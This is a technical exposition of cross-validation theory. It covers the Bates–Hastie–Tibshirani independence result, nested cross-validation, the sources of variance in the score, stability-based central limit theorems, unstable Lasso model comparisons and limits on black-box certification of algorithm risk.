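The algorithm is contrived, since it changes its method when a single example is missing, and its instability fades as $N$ grows. At $N = 100$ the average change in risk is about 0.04. It still shows that an accurate score does not require stability, even though strong enough stability guarantees one.

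The 2025 paper shows that the covariance between parts is always at least $-1/(2N)$, so it cannot cancel a large squared loss stability term. If model risk varies little across training sets, the score can be accurate only if the $K$ models have nearly the same average risk as the final one.

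## Regression: the model in hand and the average over training sets

Unlike the parity rule, least-squares regression makes predictions that change smoothly with the data, and its cross-validation score is a reasonable estimate of how well it does on average. But Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that the score contains no information about whether a particular fit is better or worse than that average. They also found that the usual confidence interval around the score can be far too narrow.

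### The score and the fitted model's own risk

Suppose that each of $N$ observations has $p$ numerical features, collected in a vector $x_i$, and an outcome

$$y_i = x_i^\top \theta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of coefficients and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares picks the coefficients $\hat\theta$ that minimise the sum of the squared residuals $y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$. Bates and colleagues proved that, once the inputs $x_i$ are fixed, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the risk of the model fitted to all $N$ observations. The proof has three steps.

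1. The model risk depends on the data only through $\hat\theta$. It equals $\sigma^2$ plus a term that grows as $\hat\theta$ moves away from $\theta$.
2. The score depends on the data only through the residuals. Add $x_i^\top\kappa$ to every outcome, for any fixed vector $\kappa$. The coefficients fitted in each fold then shift by exactly $\kappa$, so every prediction moves by as much as the outcome it predicts, and no held-out error changes. Choosing $\kappa = -\hat\theta$ turns the outcomes into the residuals and leaves the score as it was.
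3. Given the inputs, $\hat\theta$ and the residuals are independent. Least squares divides the noise into a part that a linear function of the features can imitate, which goes into the coefficients, and a remainder, which goes into the residuals. For normal noise the two parts are independent.

In the simplest case there are no features, and the model predicts the mean $\bar y$ of its training outcomes. Its risk is $\sigma^2 + (\bar y - \mu)^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the true mean and variance of the outcomes. The leave-one-out score is a fixed multiple of the sample variance. For normal data, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so the score carries no information about how far $\bar y$ is from $\mu$.

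Bates and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of two data sets with the same inputs and separate noise. If two laboratories each fit a regression to one of these data sets, the second laboratory's cross-validation score estimates the risk of the first laboratory's model exactly as well as the first laboratory's own score does.

A corollary gives the cost in accuracy. Write $R$ for the model risk and $R_X$ for its average over redraws of the noise with the inputs held fixed. Then

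$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} - R)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} - R_X)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X)\right].$$

The cross-term vanishes because, given the inputs, $R - R_X$ has mean zero and is independent of the score. The last term is never negative, so the score is at least as close in mean square to the average $R_X$ as to the risk of the model in hand.

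A simulation with 100 observations and 20 standard normal features confirmed this, with a correlation below 1% between the score and the fitted model's risk. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, formulas from the paper's proofs give an algorithm risk of $1 + 20/79$, or about 1.25, and the model risk varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.09. Almost all of this variation comes from the noise, since the standard deviation of $R_X$ is only 0.01. A rough calculation for leave-one-out gives the score a standard deviation near 0.20, so the score typically misses the algorithm risk by 0.20 and the model risk by 0.22.

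So the loss of accuracy is modest here, but an analyst cannot learn from the score whether this fit was a lucky one. For the same inputs, the score has the same distribution whether the fitted model's risk is 1.15 or 1.35. Telling the two models apart takes new data, and a thousand fresh observations would measure one model's risk with a standard error of about 0.056.

With many more observations than features, the distinction between the model's risk and the average over training sets matters little. For 20 features and 10,000 observations, the model risk has a standard deviation of about 0.0006, while the score's is about 0.014. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, however, both standard deviations shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Least squares is still self-averaging, because the standard deviation of the model risk goes to zero, but it never becomes negligible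 compared with the score's.

The theorem assumes normal noise, a correct linear model and unpenalised least squares. Under those conditions it also applies to a single split followed by refitting on all the data, to bootstrap estimates, and to Mallows's $C_p$, which adds a penalty to the training error. In simulations of ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, the correlation between score and model risk rose with strong shrinkage, to as much as 15%. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the correlation was small but larger than for least squares.

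### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual standard error for a cross-validation score is the standard deviation of the $N$ held-out losses divided by $\sqrt N$. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the score and should miss its target 10% of the time.

Bates and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The resulting intervals were meant to miss the true error rate 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have needed to be about 1.6 times wider to miss only 10% of the time.

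The cause is that the folds share data. The usual standard error treats the $N$ losses as independent, but each observation serves both as a test case and as a training example for the other folds. By symmetry, only three numbers matter: the variance $a_1$ of one loss, the covariance $a_2$ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance $a_3$ of two losses in different folds. With $m = N/K$ observations in each fold, the variance of the score is

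$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}}) = \frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (N-m)\,a_3}{N}.$$

Two losses in the same fold come from the same model, so if that model is poor, both tend to be high. Their covariance $a_2$ equals the variance of model risk across training sets. Losses in different folds have covariance $a_3$ because the two models share most of their training examples and because each test case was in the other model's training set. The usual standard error sets $a_2$ and $a_3$ to zero.

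Very small covariances between losses can add up to a large error in the estimated variance, because there are so many pairs. In the example with 90 observations, the usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65. If $a_2$ and $a_3$ were equal, a correlation of only 1.9% between losses would produce that factor.

The same problem appears in less extreme settings. In ordinary least squares with ten observations per feature, the interval missed about 15% of the time instead of 10%. With 20 features, its coverage was poor below about 400 observations.

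### Why one run cannot supply the missing covariance

Estimating $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ from the losses and putting them into the formula cannot give an unbiased estimate of the score's variance under every data distribution. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator based on a single run of $K$-fold cross-validation can.

Let $\mu$ be the mean loss. From one run we can average the squared losses, the products of two losses from the same fold, and the products of two losses from different folds. These averages have expected values $a_1 + \mu^2$, $a_2 + \mu^2$ and $a_3 + \mu^2$. To reproduce the variance formula, an estimator has to give them the weights $1/N$, $(m-1)/N$ and $(N-m)/N$. Those weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value is the variance plus $\mu^2$. Changing the weights to remove $\mu^2$ would get the covariances wrong.

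More elaborate functions of the losses have the same problem. Suppose random variation in the data shifts all $N$ losses by the same amount. Within one run, this shift is indistinguishable from a different mean loss, and we would need other data sets to see that it varies. In this respect, one run of cross-validation is like a single realisation of a non-ergodic process.

An analyst can avoid the proof's conclusion either by assuming something about the algorithm, such as stability, that makes the covariances negligible, or by running cross-validation more than once.

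### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues took the second way. The inner loop of their nested cross-validation measures how far a cross-validation score typically lies from the truth, whereas the common procedure of the same name uses its inner loop to tune a model's settings. Their method runs cross-validation on part of the data and compares the score with the result on examples that the run did not use.

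Let $\hat E$ be the cross-validation score computed from a subset of the data, $R'$ the risk of the model trained on that whole subset, and $\bar e$ that model's average loss on the examples outside it. Nobody can observe $R'$, but

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat E - R')^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat E - \bar e)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar e - R')^2\right].$$

This holds because the outside examples are independent of the subset, so their noise around $R'$ averages to zero whatever the value of $\hat E$. We can get both terms on the right from the data. The first is the squared gap between two computed numbers, and the second is ordinary test-set noise.

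1. Divide the data at random into $K$ folds and set one aside.
2. Run $(K-1)$-fold cross-validation on the others to get $\hat E$.
3. Train a model on all of the others, test it on the fold set aside to get $\bar e$, and record $(\hat E - \bar e)^2$ together with the variance of the losses in that fold divided by its size.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions. The average of the squared gaps minus the average of the noise terms estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation.

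The estimate is unbiased for cross-validation with $K-1$ folds on a data set smaller by one fold, so Bates and colleagues rescale it slightly to fit the full sample. They also correct the score for the smaller training sets. Cross-validation estimates the algorithm risk more precisely than the risk of the fitted model, but their interval targets the risk of the fitted model because they know how to estimate the mean squared error only for that risk. The interval is wide enough to allow for luck in the fit, but it does not show whether a particular fit was lucky.

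In a second set of experiments, they counted how often each 90% interval missed the fitted model's risk:

| Data | Ordinary interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width, nested relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated yes/no outcomes, 100 observations, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated yes/no outcomes, 90 observations, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated numerical outcomes, 100 observations, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
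| Crime rates, 50 US communities, 99 features | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Corn or oats from radar images, 100 observations, 174 features | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

Nested cross-validation had a miss rate closer to 10% in every row, though the rate was still too high on the smallest data sets. It needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, because the estimate stabilizes only after about 200 random divisions. That took about ten seconds for the example with 90 observations but would be infeasible for a large neural network. A single 80/20 split needs far less computation and avoids the shared data, but its intervals in the same simulations were more than twice as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation.

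### Split noise and sampling variance

Simply repeating ordinary cross-validation with new random divisions is no substitute, because it reduces split noise and leaves the sampling variance as it was. O'Connell and Speiser define the two parts exactly, with $D$ for the data and $I$ for the random assignment to training and test sets:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_I[\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} \mid D]\right)}_{\text{sampling variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_I(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} \mid D)\right]}_{\text{split noise}}.$$

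Averaging $r$ independent repetitions of $K$-fold cross-validation divides the variance due to the random splits by $r$. For well-behaved algorithms, that variance is a vanishing share of the total, so a standard error computed from the spread between repetitions makes the score look far more certain than it is.

To find what determines the sampling variance, O'Connell and Speiser follow each observation through its two roles. As a test case it contributes its own loss, and some cases are harder than others. Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of that contribution, after averaging over training sets. As a training example it shifts the risk of the models it helps to fit. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of that shift, multiplied by the size of the training set to put it on the same scale, and let $\sigma_{VT}$ be the covariance between the two effects. For $K$-fold cross-validation the leading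 part of the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_{VT}}{N}.$$

The usual standard error estimates only $\sigma_V^2/N$, which is sometimes harmless. A fitting method that minimises the same smooth loss that cross-validation reports ends up near a minimum of the risk, where small changes in the model hardly change the risk, so the training terms become negligible as the data grow. This explains why the least-squares intervals recover once observations greatly outnumber features.

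The training terms can remain when the reported loss differs from the one the method minimises. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a kernel smoother, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby training outcomes, and scored its predicted probabilities by squared error. The training terms made up 45% of the leading variance. Leaving them out makes the standard error 26% too small, and a 90% interval built from it would miss the algorithm risk about 22% of the time. The training terms can also be negative, which makes the usual interval too wide.

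The formula also shows how much split noise random splits add by testing some observations more often than others. With 80/20 splits and negligible training terms, ten random splits have 1.4 times the variance of a single five-fold run, although they need twice as many model fits. With a hundred random splits, the variance is still 4% higher than that of the five-fold run.

Under their conditions, O'Connell and Speiser find that the leading variance does not depend on the number of folds, and that leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance. This contradicts the common view that leave-one-out scores vary a lot because the training sets overlap. The result assumes that the joint effects of several observations add little to the variance. The majority rule on coin-flip labels, for which leave-one-out was the least accurate scheme, violates this assumption. Every test case has an average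 loss of about one half and the risk of the rule is always one half, so $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are both practically zero, and almost all of the variance comes from joint effects.

### What many splits gained in practice

When an algorithm's fits vary a lot from one training set to the next, split noise can be large, and extra splits then help more than the usual advice suggests. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) measures this benefit as a "sample gain", which is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to match the precision of the average over many splits.

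In the main simulation, each algorithm trained on 1,000 examples and each test set held 20% of the data. After 200 random splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for an ensemble of randomised trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on random features that the algorithm redraws at every fit. Gains reached about 11 after only 20 splits on real data, where image models classified tissue scans and language models predicted star ratings from reviews. In every setting the gain was still rising after five splits, when five-fold cross-validation has tested every example once.

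A gain of about 5 is what one would expect if every split produced nearly the same model, since the whole data set is five times the size of one test set. Larger gains arise because different models make different mistakes on the same test case, and averaging over models smooths out those differences. Eve and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega},$$

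where $K$ is the number of splits and $\omega$, which they call the redundancy, is the test fraction multiplied by the correlation between two models' losses on the test cases they share. If two ridge regressions make almost identical errors, $\omega$ is about 0.2 and the formula gives 4.9 for 200 splits. A gain of 15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

An analyst can estimate the redundancy after three splits and stop early if it is high. Across 663 simulated configurations, the rank correlation between this early estimate and the gain after 20 splits was −0.81. Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split is a poor substitute for new splits, because it averages out the randomness in each fit but not the randomness in which examples landed in the test set.

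Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own risk, measured on a very large separate data set, before they compute the variance. The gain therefore describes how precisely the score estimates the average risk of the models in that run. It does not measure how much their risks differ from one another or how far the next model's risk might lie from the average. This limitation matters most for the algorithms with the largest gains.

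One of their experiments shows how much that can matter. They trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews to predict the ratings. BERT had a slightly higher mean score. XLM-RoBERTa won on most individual splits, but it occasionally failed to learn the task, which pulled its mean down. BERT came first in 24% of runs when the models were compared on a single split, and in 56% when their scores were averaged over 20 splits. Averaging was better at finding the algorithm with the higher mean, but someone who planned to train once would probably have got a better model from XLM-RoBERTa, at the risk of a failed run.

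### Three targets and two central limit theorems

An interval can aim at the final model's risk $R$, at the average risk $\tilde R$ of the $K$ models in the run, or at the algorithm risk $R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})$ for the folds' training size $n$. The error of the score as an estimate of algorithm risk has two parts:

$$\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} - R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \left(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} - \tilde R\right) + \left(\tilde R - R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})\right).$$

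The first part is noise from testing on a finite number of examples. The second comes from the random draw of training data, which made these $K$ models better or worse than usual.

A central limit theorem gives conditions under which an error like this, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution, which justifies the multiplier of 1.645 in a 90% interval. Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved one for the first part alone. Their target is $\tilde R$, which already includes the effect of the particular training data, so that effect does not count as error. The theorem holds if centred loss stability, the $\gamma$ of Kumar and colleagues, shrinks faster than $\sigma_V^2/N$. Under that condition, a test case's loss minus its model's risk hardly depends on which training set produced the model. The first part then behaves like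 an average of $N$ independent terms, one per observation, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies.

For this target the usual standard error is correct in large samples, and the theorem also covers leave-one-out. Bayle and colleagues checked it on large data sets of particle collisions and flight delays, drawing 500 training sets at each of several sizes between 700 and 11,000. With stable settings for random forests, neural networks and penalised regressions, the 95% intervals covered $\tilde R$ close to 95% of the time even at the smallest size. They were also narrower than the standard alternatives in the examples the paper shows. In the ridge regression experiment, an interval based on a proven stability bound instead of a large-sample approximation was at least 91 times as wide. In less stable settings, the intervals for a single algorithm remained good, but tests comparing two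 algorithms gave too many false positives.

Essentially the same interval failed in the example with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Bates and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that the sample may be too small for the large-sample theory to apply, and the algorithm may also be unstable at that size. The second is that the interval may be suited to $\tilde R$ rather than to the two targets they checked. Even in their least-squares simulation, the correlation between the score and $\tilde R$ was only 8.5%.

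Austern and Zhou proved the corresponding theorem for algorithm risk. Its variance accounts for both parts of the error and equals $(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\sigma_{VT})/N$. The theorem also requires more of the algorithm, because the loss itself must be stable, not just the loss minus the model's risk, and the effect of changing one example must depend little on changes to another.

Lei proved simplified versions of both theorems and gave a condition under which the two targets coincide. In O'Connell and Speiser's terms, the condition is $\sigma_T^2 = 0$, meaning that no single training example has a lasting effect on the model risk at the scale that matters. The difference between the targets then shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, so an interval for one also works for the other. By the Efron–Stein inequality, a simple sufficient condition is that replacing one training example typically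 changes the model risk by much less than $1/n$. The variance of the model risk is then much less than $1/n$, and the second part of the error is negligible compared with the first.

Predicting with the mean passes the test easily. With 1,000 normal observations of variance 1, the standard deviation is about 0.045 for the score and 0.0014 for the model risk, so the choice of target makes no practical difference. Least squares fails the test if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, because the variances of the model risk and the score are then both of order $1/N$.

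If the targets differ, an interval for algorithm risk needs an estimate of the training terms, which is hard to get. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, using least squares with 20 features and 200 observations, intervals from Austern and Zhou's estimator were about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation, though with 800 observations they were not too conservative. Lei finds it unclear how to estimate the variance consistently without extra data, but shows that a few extra observations can be enough. The analyst swaps one of them into the data set, reruns the whole cross-validation, records how much the score changes, and repeats this with each of the others. Half the average squared change, multiplied by $N^2$, estimates the variance that the theorem needs. Under somewhat stronger stability conditions, the number of extra observations only has to grow with $N$, however slowly.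 Lei suggests holding out about $\sqrt N$ of them, which for 10,000 observations means 100 reruns.

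## Comparing two nearly identical Lasso models

Analysts often use cross-validation to choose between two algorithms. They train both on the same folds, subtract one loss from the other on every test example, and put the usual interval around the average difference. If the interval excludes zero, they conclude that one algorithm is better. Breiman and colleagues used normal approximations of this kind in a 1984 book, but Aki Vehtari (2020) remarked in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* that there was still surprisingly little theory on whether they are valid.

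A confidence interval can be valid for each of two algorithms but fail for the difference between them. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) prove that the condition that justifies the interval fails in one of the simplest comparisons, between two fits of the same method to the same data with slightly different settings.

### The Lasso and soft-thresholding

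The Lasso is least-squares regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It picks the vector $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - x_i^\top\theta\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\theta_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients harder towards zero. The pull is as strong on a small coefficient as on a large one, so small coefficients end at exactly zero and their features drop out of the model. People use the Lasso when they suspect that only some of their features matter.

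Soft-thresholding does nearly the same thing as the Lasso in two steps. It fits ordinary least squares, then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/n$, setting any that would cross zero to 0. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, a coefficient of 2.30 becomes 2.20, one of −0.50 becomes −0.40, and one of 0.04 becomes 0. The two methods give identical fits when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled in the sample. Bayle, Janson and Mackey therefore develop the theory for soft-thresholding and extend it to the Lasso by bounding the distance between the two fits.

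They assume ideal data: a correct linear model, independent standard normal features, normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a fixed number of features $p$ while $n$ grows. These narrow assumptions make a negative result stronger, because real data are seldom so well behaved.

### Stability measured against the noise

Let $h$ be whatever cross-validation averages, either one model's loss on a test example or the difference between two models' losses. Let $\gamma$ be the centred loss stability of $h$, and let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of $h$ across test examples after averaging over training sets. The relative stability of $h$ is

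$$r = \frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma_V^2}.$$

Small values are good. When the score serves as an estimate of $\tilde R$, the average risk of the $K$ models in the run, its error has a variance of at least $\sigma_V^2/N$. Anything above that comes from differences between the training sets. Bayle and colleagues bounded this extra variance in 2020, and in terms of $r$ their bound gives

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{N} \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\left(\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} - \tilde R\right) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_V^2}{N}\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\,r\right).$$

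With $r = 0.01$, the extra variance is at most 1.5% of $\sigma_V^2/N$. If $r$ goes to zero as the data grow, the extra variance becomes negligible, and the central limit theorem for cross-validation justifies the usual interval. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interval is valid if $r$ stays large.

Two rules from earlier sections have values of $r$ at opposite extremes. The rule that predicts with the mean of normal data has $\gamma = 8/n^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$ close to 2, so $r$ is about $4/n$. The parity rule has an expected loss of one half on every test example, so $\sigma_V^2$ is zero and $r$ is infinite at every sample size.

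For one algorithm on noisy data, $\sigma_V^2$ usually converges to a positive constant, because some outcomes lie further from any reasonable prediction than others. It is then enough for $\gamma$ to shrink faster than $1/n$, which it does for many methods. Subtracting one good model's loss from another's removes most of this variation, since both models have almost the same error on an unusual outcome. The denominator of $r$ then shrinks too, so $\gamma$ has to shrink even faster.

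### One fit and the difference between two

Bayle, Janson and Mackey compare a penalty $\lambda$ with a penalty $\lambda + \delta$ for a constant $\delta$. They let $\lambda$ grow without limit but no faster than $\sqrt n$, which is realistic because the penalties that cross-validation chose in their simulations clustered around a constant times $\sqrt n$. They also assume that at least one true coefficient is zero, and $s$ is the number of nonzero true coefficients. The last two rows of the table apply the theory to the design of their simulations, which has ten features, six with a true coefficient of zero, $\sigma = 10$, $\lambda = \sqrt n$ and $\delta = 1$.

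| Soft-thresholding | One model | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_V^2$ | settles at $2\sigma^4$ | shrinks like $4\sigma^2 s\,\delta^2/n^2$ |
| $\gamma$ | shrinks like $1/n^2$ | shrinks no faster than $1/n^{2.5}$ |
| $r$ | shrinks like $1/n$ | grows at least like $\sqrt n$ |
| $r$ at $n = 900$, roughly | 0.04 | 35 |
| $r$ at $n = 90{,}000$, roughly | 0.0004 | 350 |

In absolute terms the comparison looks very stable, because its $\gamma$ goes to zero faster than the single model's. An analyst who checked only $\gamma$, or checked each model separately, would see no problem. The Lasso theorems give the same lower bound on $r$ for the comparison. For a single Lasso fit, they show that $r$ goes to zero but not how fast.

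### Why coefficients near the threshold cause the trouble

When both models are close to the truth, the difference between their losses on a test example with features $x_0$ and noise $\varepsilon_0$ is approximately

$$2\,\varepsilon_0\, x_0^\top\left(\hat\theta_{\lambda+\delta} - \hat\theta_{\lambda}\right),$$

so only the gap between the two coefficient vectors matters. For a feature that truly counts, both penalties eventually leave the coefficient well away from zero, and the two versions differ by exactly $\delta/n$. That gap is the same for practically every training set, so replacing an example does not alter it. These features produce the whole of $\sigma_V^2$ and almost none of $\gamma$.

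If a feature's true coefficient is zero, however, its least-squares estimate is pure noise with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\lambda$ near $\sqrt n$, the threshold $\lambda/n$ is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the estimate may fall on either side of it in magnitude. Both models keep the feature if the estimate is above the threshold, in which case their coefficients differ by $\delta/n$; otherwise both drop it and the gap is zero.

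Replacing one training example moves the estimate by about $\sigma/n$, but with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$ this pushes it across the threshold. The gap then jumps by $\delta/n$, as much as a real feature contributes in total. The mean squared change is therefore of order $1/n^2$ times $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/n^{2.5}$. Relative stability would require it to fall faster than $1/n^3$.

The same crossing causes no problem for a single model. Its coefficient shrinks continuously to zero, and its loss changes no more abruptly there than anywhere else.

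The zero coefficients also make $\sigma_V^2$ a poor guide to the spread in any one run. A useless feature is as likely to enter the model with a positive sign as with a negative one, so its effect on the expected loss difference cancels over many training sets. But the training sets for the folds of one run share most of their data, so if one fold's models keep the feature, the others usually keep it with the same sign, and it adds to the variation in all of them.

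### The simulations

The four nonzero true coefficients were 3, 1, −5 and 3. Bayle, Janson and Mackey ran ten-fold cross-validation on data sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 observations, 50,000 times at each size. They estimated $\gamma$ and $\sigma_V^2$ separately from five million random draws.

The rates matched the theory, and for the comparison $r$ grew like $\sqrt n$, the slowest growth the theorem allows. For one model, the error of the score divided by its theoretical standard error followed the standard normal curve even at moderate sample sizes. For the difference between the two models, the errors still formed a bell curve, but it was too wide and stayed too wide in larger samples. The usual variance estimate was larger than $\sigma_V^2$ but smaller than the true variance.

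They plotted the coverage of Lasso intervals at the largest sample size against the level that each interval was meant to reach. Coverage matched that level for a single model but was far too low for the comparison. They report coverage only in plots, but a large-sample calculation for soft-thresholding in this design shows roughly how large the shortfall is. The true variance of the score is about 4.4 times $\sigma_V^2/N$, and the usual estimate is about 2.4 times $\sigma_V^2/N$. A 95% interval would then contain the true difference about 65% of the time if built from $\sigma_V^2$ itself, as in the Lasso plot, and about 85% of the time if built from the usual estimate.

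At that sample size, the value of $r$ allows a variance about 500 times $\sigma_V^2/N$, but a large $r$ doesn't determine how large the variance actually is. Two training sets that differ by a whole fold seldom both put the same estimate right at the threshold, so the covariance between folds stays well below its upper limit.

An analyst would not fix the penalty at $\sqrt n$, so Bayle, Janson and Mackey repeated the Lasso experiment with a penalty chosen from the data. Within each of the ten training sets, they ran nine-fold cross-validation over a grid of penalties, narrowing the grid around the best value several times. They then compared the model fitted with the chosen penalty to the model fitted with that penalty plus one. Again, the interval for a single model was accurate and the interval for the difference failed.

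With 100,000 observations, the heavier penalty lowers the risk, which is about 100, by only about 0.000003 on average, so picking the wrong model would make no noticeable difference. The errors matter when the difference is itself the claim, as when a paper reports a statistically significant improvement from a small change to a method. Bayle, Janson and Mackey present the Lasso pair as a stylised version of that situation.

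### Which comparisons to trust

Some comparisons are stable. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, so it has no threshold to cross. In the simulations, its $\gamma$ for the difference fell like $1/n^4$ while $\sigma_V^2$ fell like $1/n^2$, so $r$ went to zero. The comparison was also stable for soft-thresholding when all ten true coefficients were nonzero. But a single true zero makes it unstable, and analysts usually choose the Lasso because some of the coefficients may be zero.

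Comparing two quite different algorithms can also be safe. If they converge to different predictions, the variance of the difference in their losses does not vanish, and ordinary stability is enough for a valid test. In the 2020 experiments by Bayle and colleagues, tests comparing logistic regression with a neural network on particle collisions, and a random forest with ridge regression on flight delays, gave false positives less than the nominal 5% of the time. When they made the algorithms less stable by weakening the regularisation of a neural network and deepening the trees of a random forest, every test except the one based on a single held-out set gave too many false positives.

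Bayle, Janson and Mackey expect the problem to extend beyond the Lasso but make no claims about other methods. They also leave open whether a comparison with a large $r$ always yields a bad interval. They advise verifying relative stability before using cross-validation to test for an improvement, but they have no simple condition for an analyst to look up.

With plenty of data, $r$ can be estimated directly. To get $\gamma$, the analyst replaces one training example, refits both models, and records how the centred loss difference changes on a large separate test set. To get $\sigma_V^2$, the analyst trains both models on several non-overlapping subsets, averages the loss difference over the subsets, and measures how that average varies across test examples. Estimating $\gamma$ takes many replacements, because few of them move a useless coefficient across the threshold. In the simulated design,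 about one in six does so at $n = 900$, but only about one in sixty at $n = 90{,}000$, so twenty replacements on the larger data set would probably miss the problem.

With a single held-out set, the ordinary confidence interval for comparing two fixed models does not require stability. However, that interval is wider, and the conclusion covers only those two models. Luo and Barber show that a conclusion about the algorithms themselves is harder to reach, whatever the method.

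Bayle, Janson and Mackey offer another fallback that requires only a valid interval for each model separately. To cover the difference 95% of the time, take a 97.5% interval for each model's risk, from $L_1$ to $U_1$ and from $L_2$ to $U_2$, and use

$$\left[\,L_1 - U_2,\; U_1 - L_2\,\right].$$

Each interval misses at most 2.5% of the time in large samples, so the combined interval misses at most 5% of the time. The combined interval is much wider than the usual one because it doesn't account for the two scores rising and falling together. With 100,000 observations in the simulated design, it would extend about 2 on either side of the estimated difference, whereas the usual interval extends about 0.000004. It therefore could not detect a gain of three millionths, but it would be adequate for comparing two models whose risks differed by 5.

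## Checking an unknown algorithm from data alone

The confidence intervals of the last two sections depend on stability, which theorists have proved for fairly simple methods such as ridge regression. An analyst who downloads a training package with thousands of lines of code usually has no such proof. The analyst can run the package on any data and look at what it returns, but in general needs far more data than one training run uses to learn in this way whether the package's algorithm risk is low, or even whether it is stable.

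### What a black-box test may do

Kim and Barber (2022) formally defined this kind of checking in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, and Luo and Barber adapted the definition to algorithm risk. A black-box test starts from $N$ examples and proceeds as follows.

1. Construct a training set and choose a seed. The training set may be a subsample of the data, an altered copy of them or a pure simulation.
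2. Run the algorithm on it and examine the fitted model.
3. Use everything learned so far to design another training set and seed, and run the algorithm again, as often as desired.
4. Stop, and either certify the algorithm or decline to.

Cross-validation becomes a black-box test if the analyst certifies the algorithm whenever the score is below a threshold $\tau$. The definition of a black-box test excludes only checks that would take infinitely many runs, such as finding the largest loss that adding any possible example could cause.

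Luo and Barber call a test valid if, whatever the distribution, it certifies any algorithm whose risk is $\tau$ or more with probability at most $\alpha$. Its power is the probability that it certifies an algorithm whose risk is below $\tau$. A test that ignores the data and certifies every algorithm with probability 5% is valid at $\alpha = 5\%$. Its power is also 5%, so a useful test needs a power far above that.

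### Certifying a low algorithm risk

If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error on unbounded outcomes, Luo and Barber prove that no valid black-box test has more power than certifying at random. For a bounded loss, let $R$ be the algorithm risk at training size $n$, and $R^{\max}$ the largest risk that any model could have on the distribution. Apart from a correction to $\tau$ that is negligible here, their bound is

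$$\text{power} \le \alpha\left(\frac{R^{\max} - R}{R^{\max} - \tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

With 10,000 examples and training sets of 5,000, the exponent is 2. Suppose the labels are yes or no, a perfect classifier exists (so $R^{\max} = 1$), and the analyst wants to certify an error rate below 20%. If the algorithm's true error rate is 10%, no valid test certifies it more than 6.3% of the time. If the algorithm never makes an error, the limit is 7.8%.

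The limit is so low because a bad algorithm can look like a good one on the data at hand. Kim and Barber describe this idea for stability, and it can be adapted to risk. Suppose one algorithm never errs. A second algorithm works the same way, except that when the training set contains a certain trigger value, it returns a model that is always wrong. The trigger is an input value that the test will never try, and such a value always exists if inputs are real numbers. Suppose also that one example in 22,400 has the trigger value. Then 20% of all training sets of 5,000 contain it, so the second algorithm has a risk of 20%, and a valid test may certify it at most 5% of the time. But 64% of all data sets of 10,000 examples do not contain the trigger, and on those the two algorithms give identical results in every run. A test that certified the first algorithm more than 7.8% of the time would therefore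 certify the second more than 5% of the time.

Reshuffling does not help. An analyst can split the 10,000 examples in half in an enormous number of ways, but if the trigger is not among the examples, no half will contain it. For finding the trigger, the data contain about two independent training sets.

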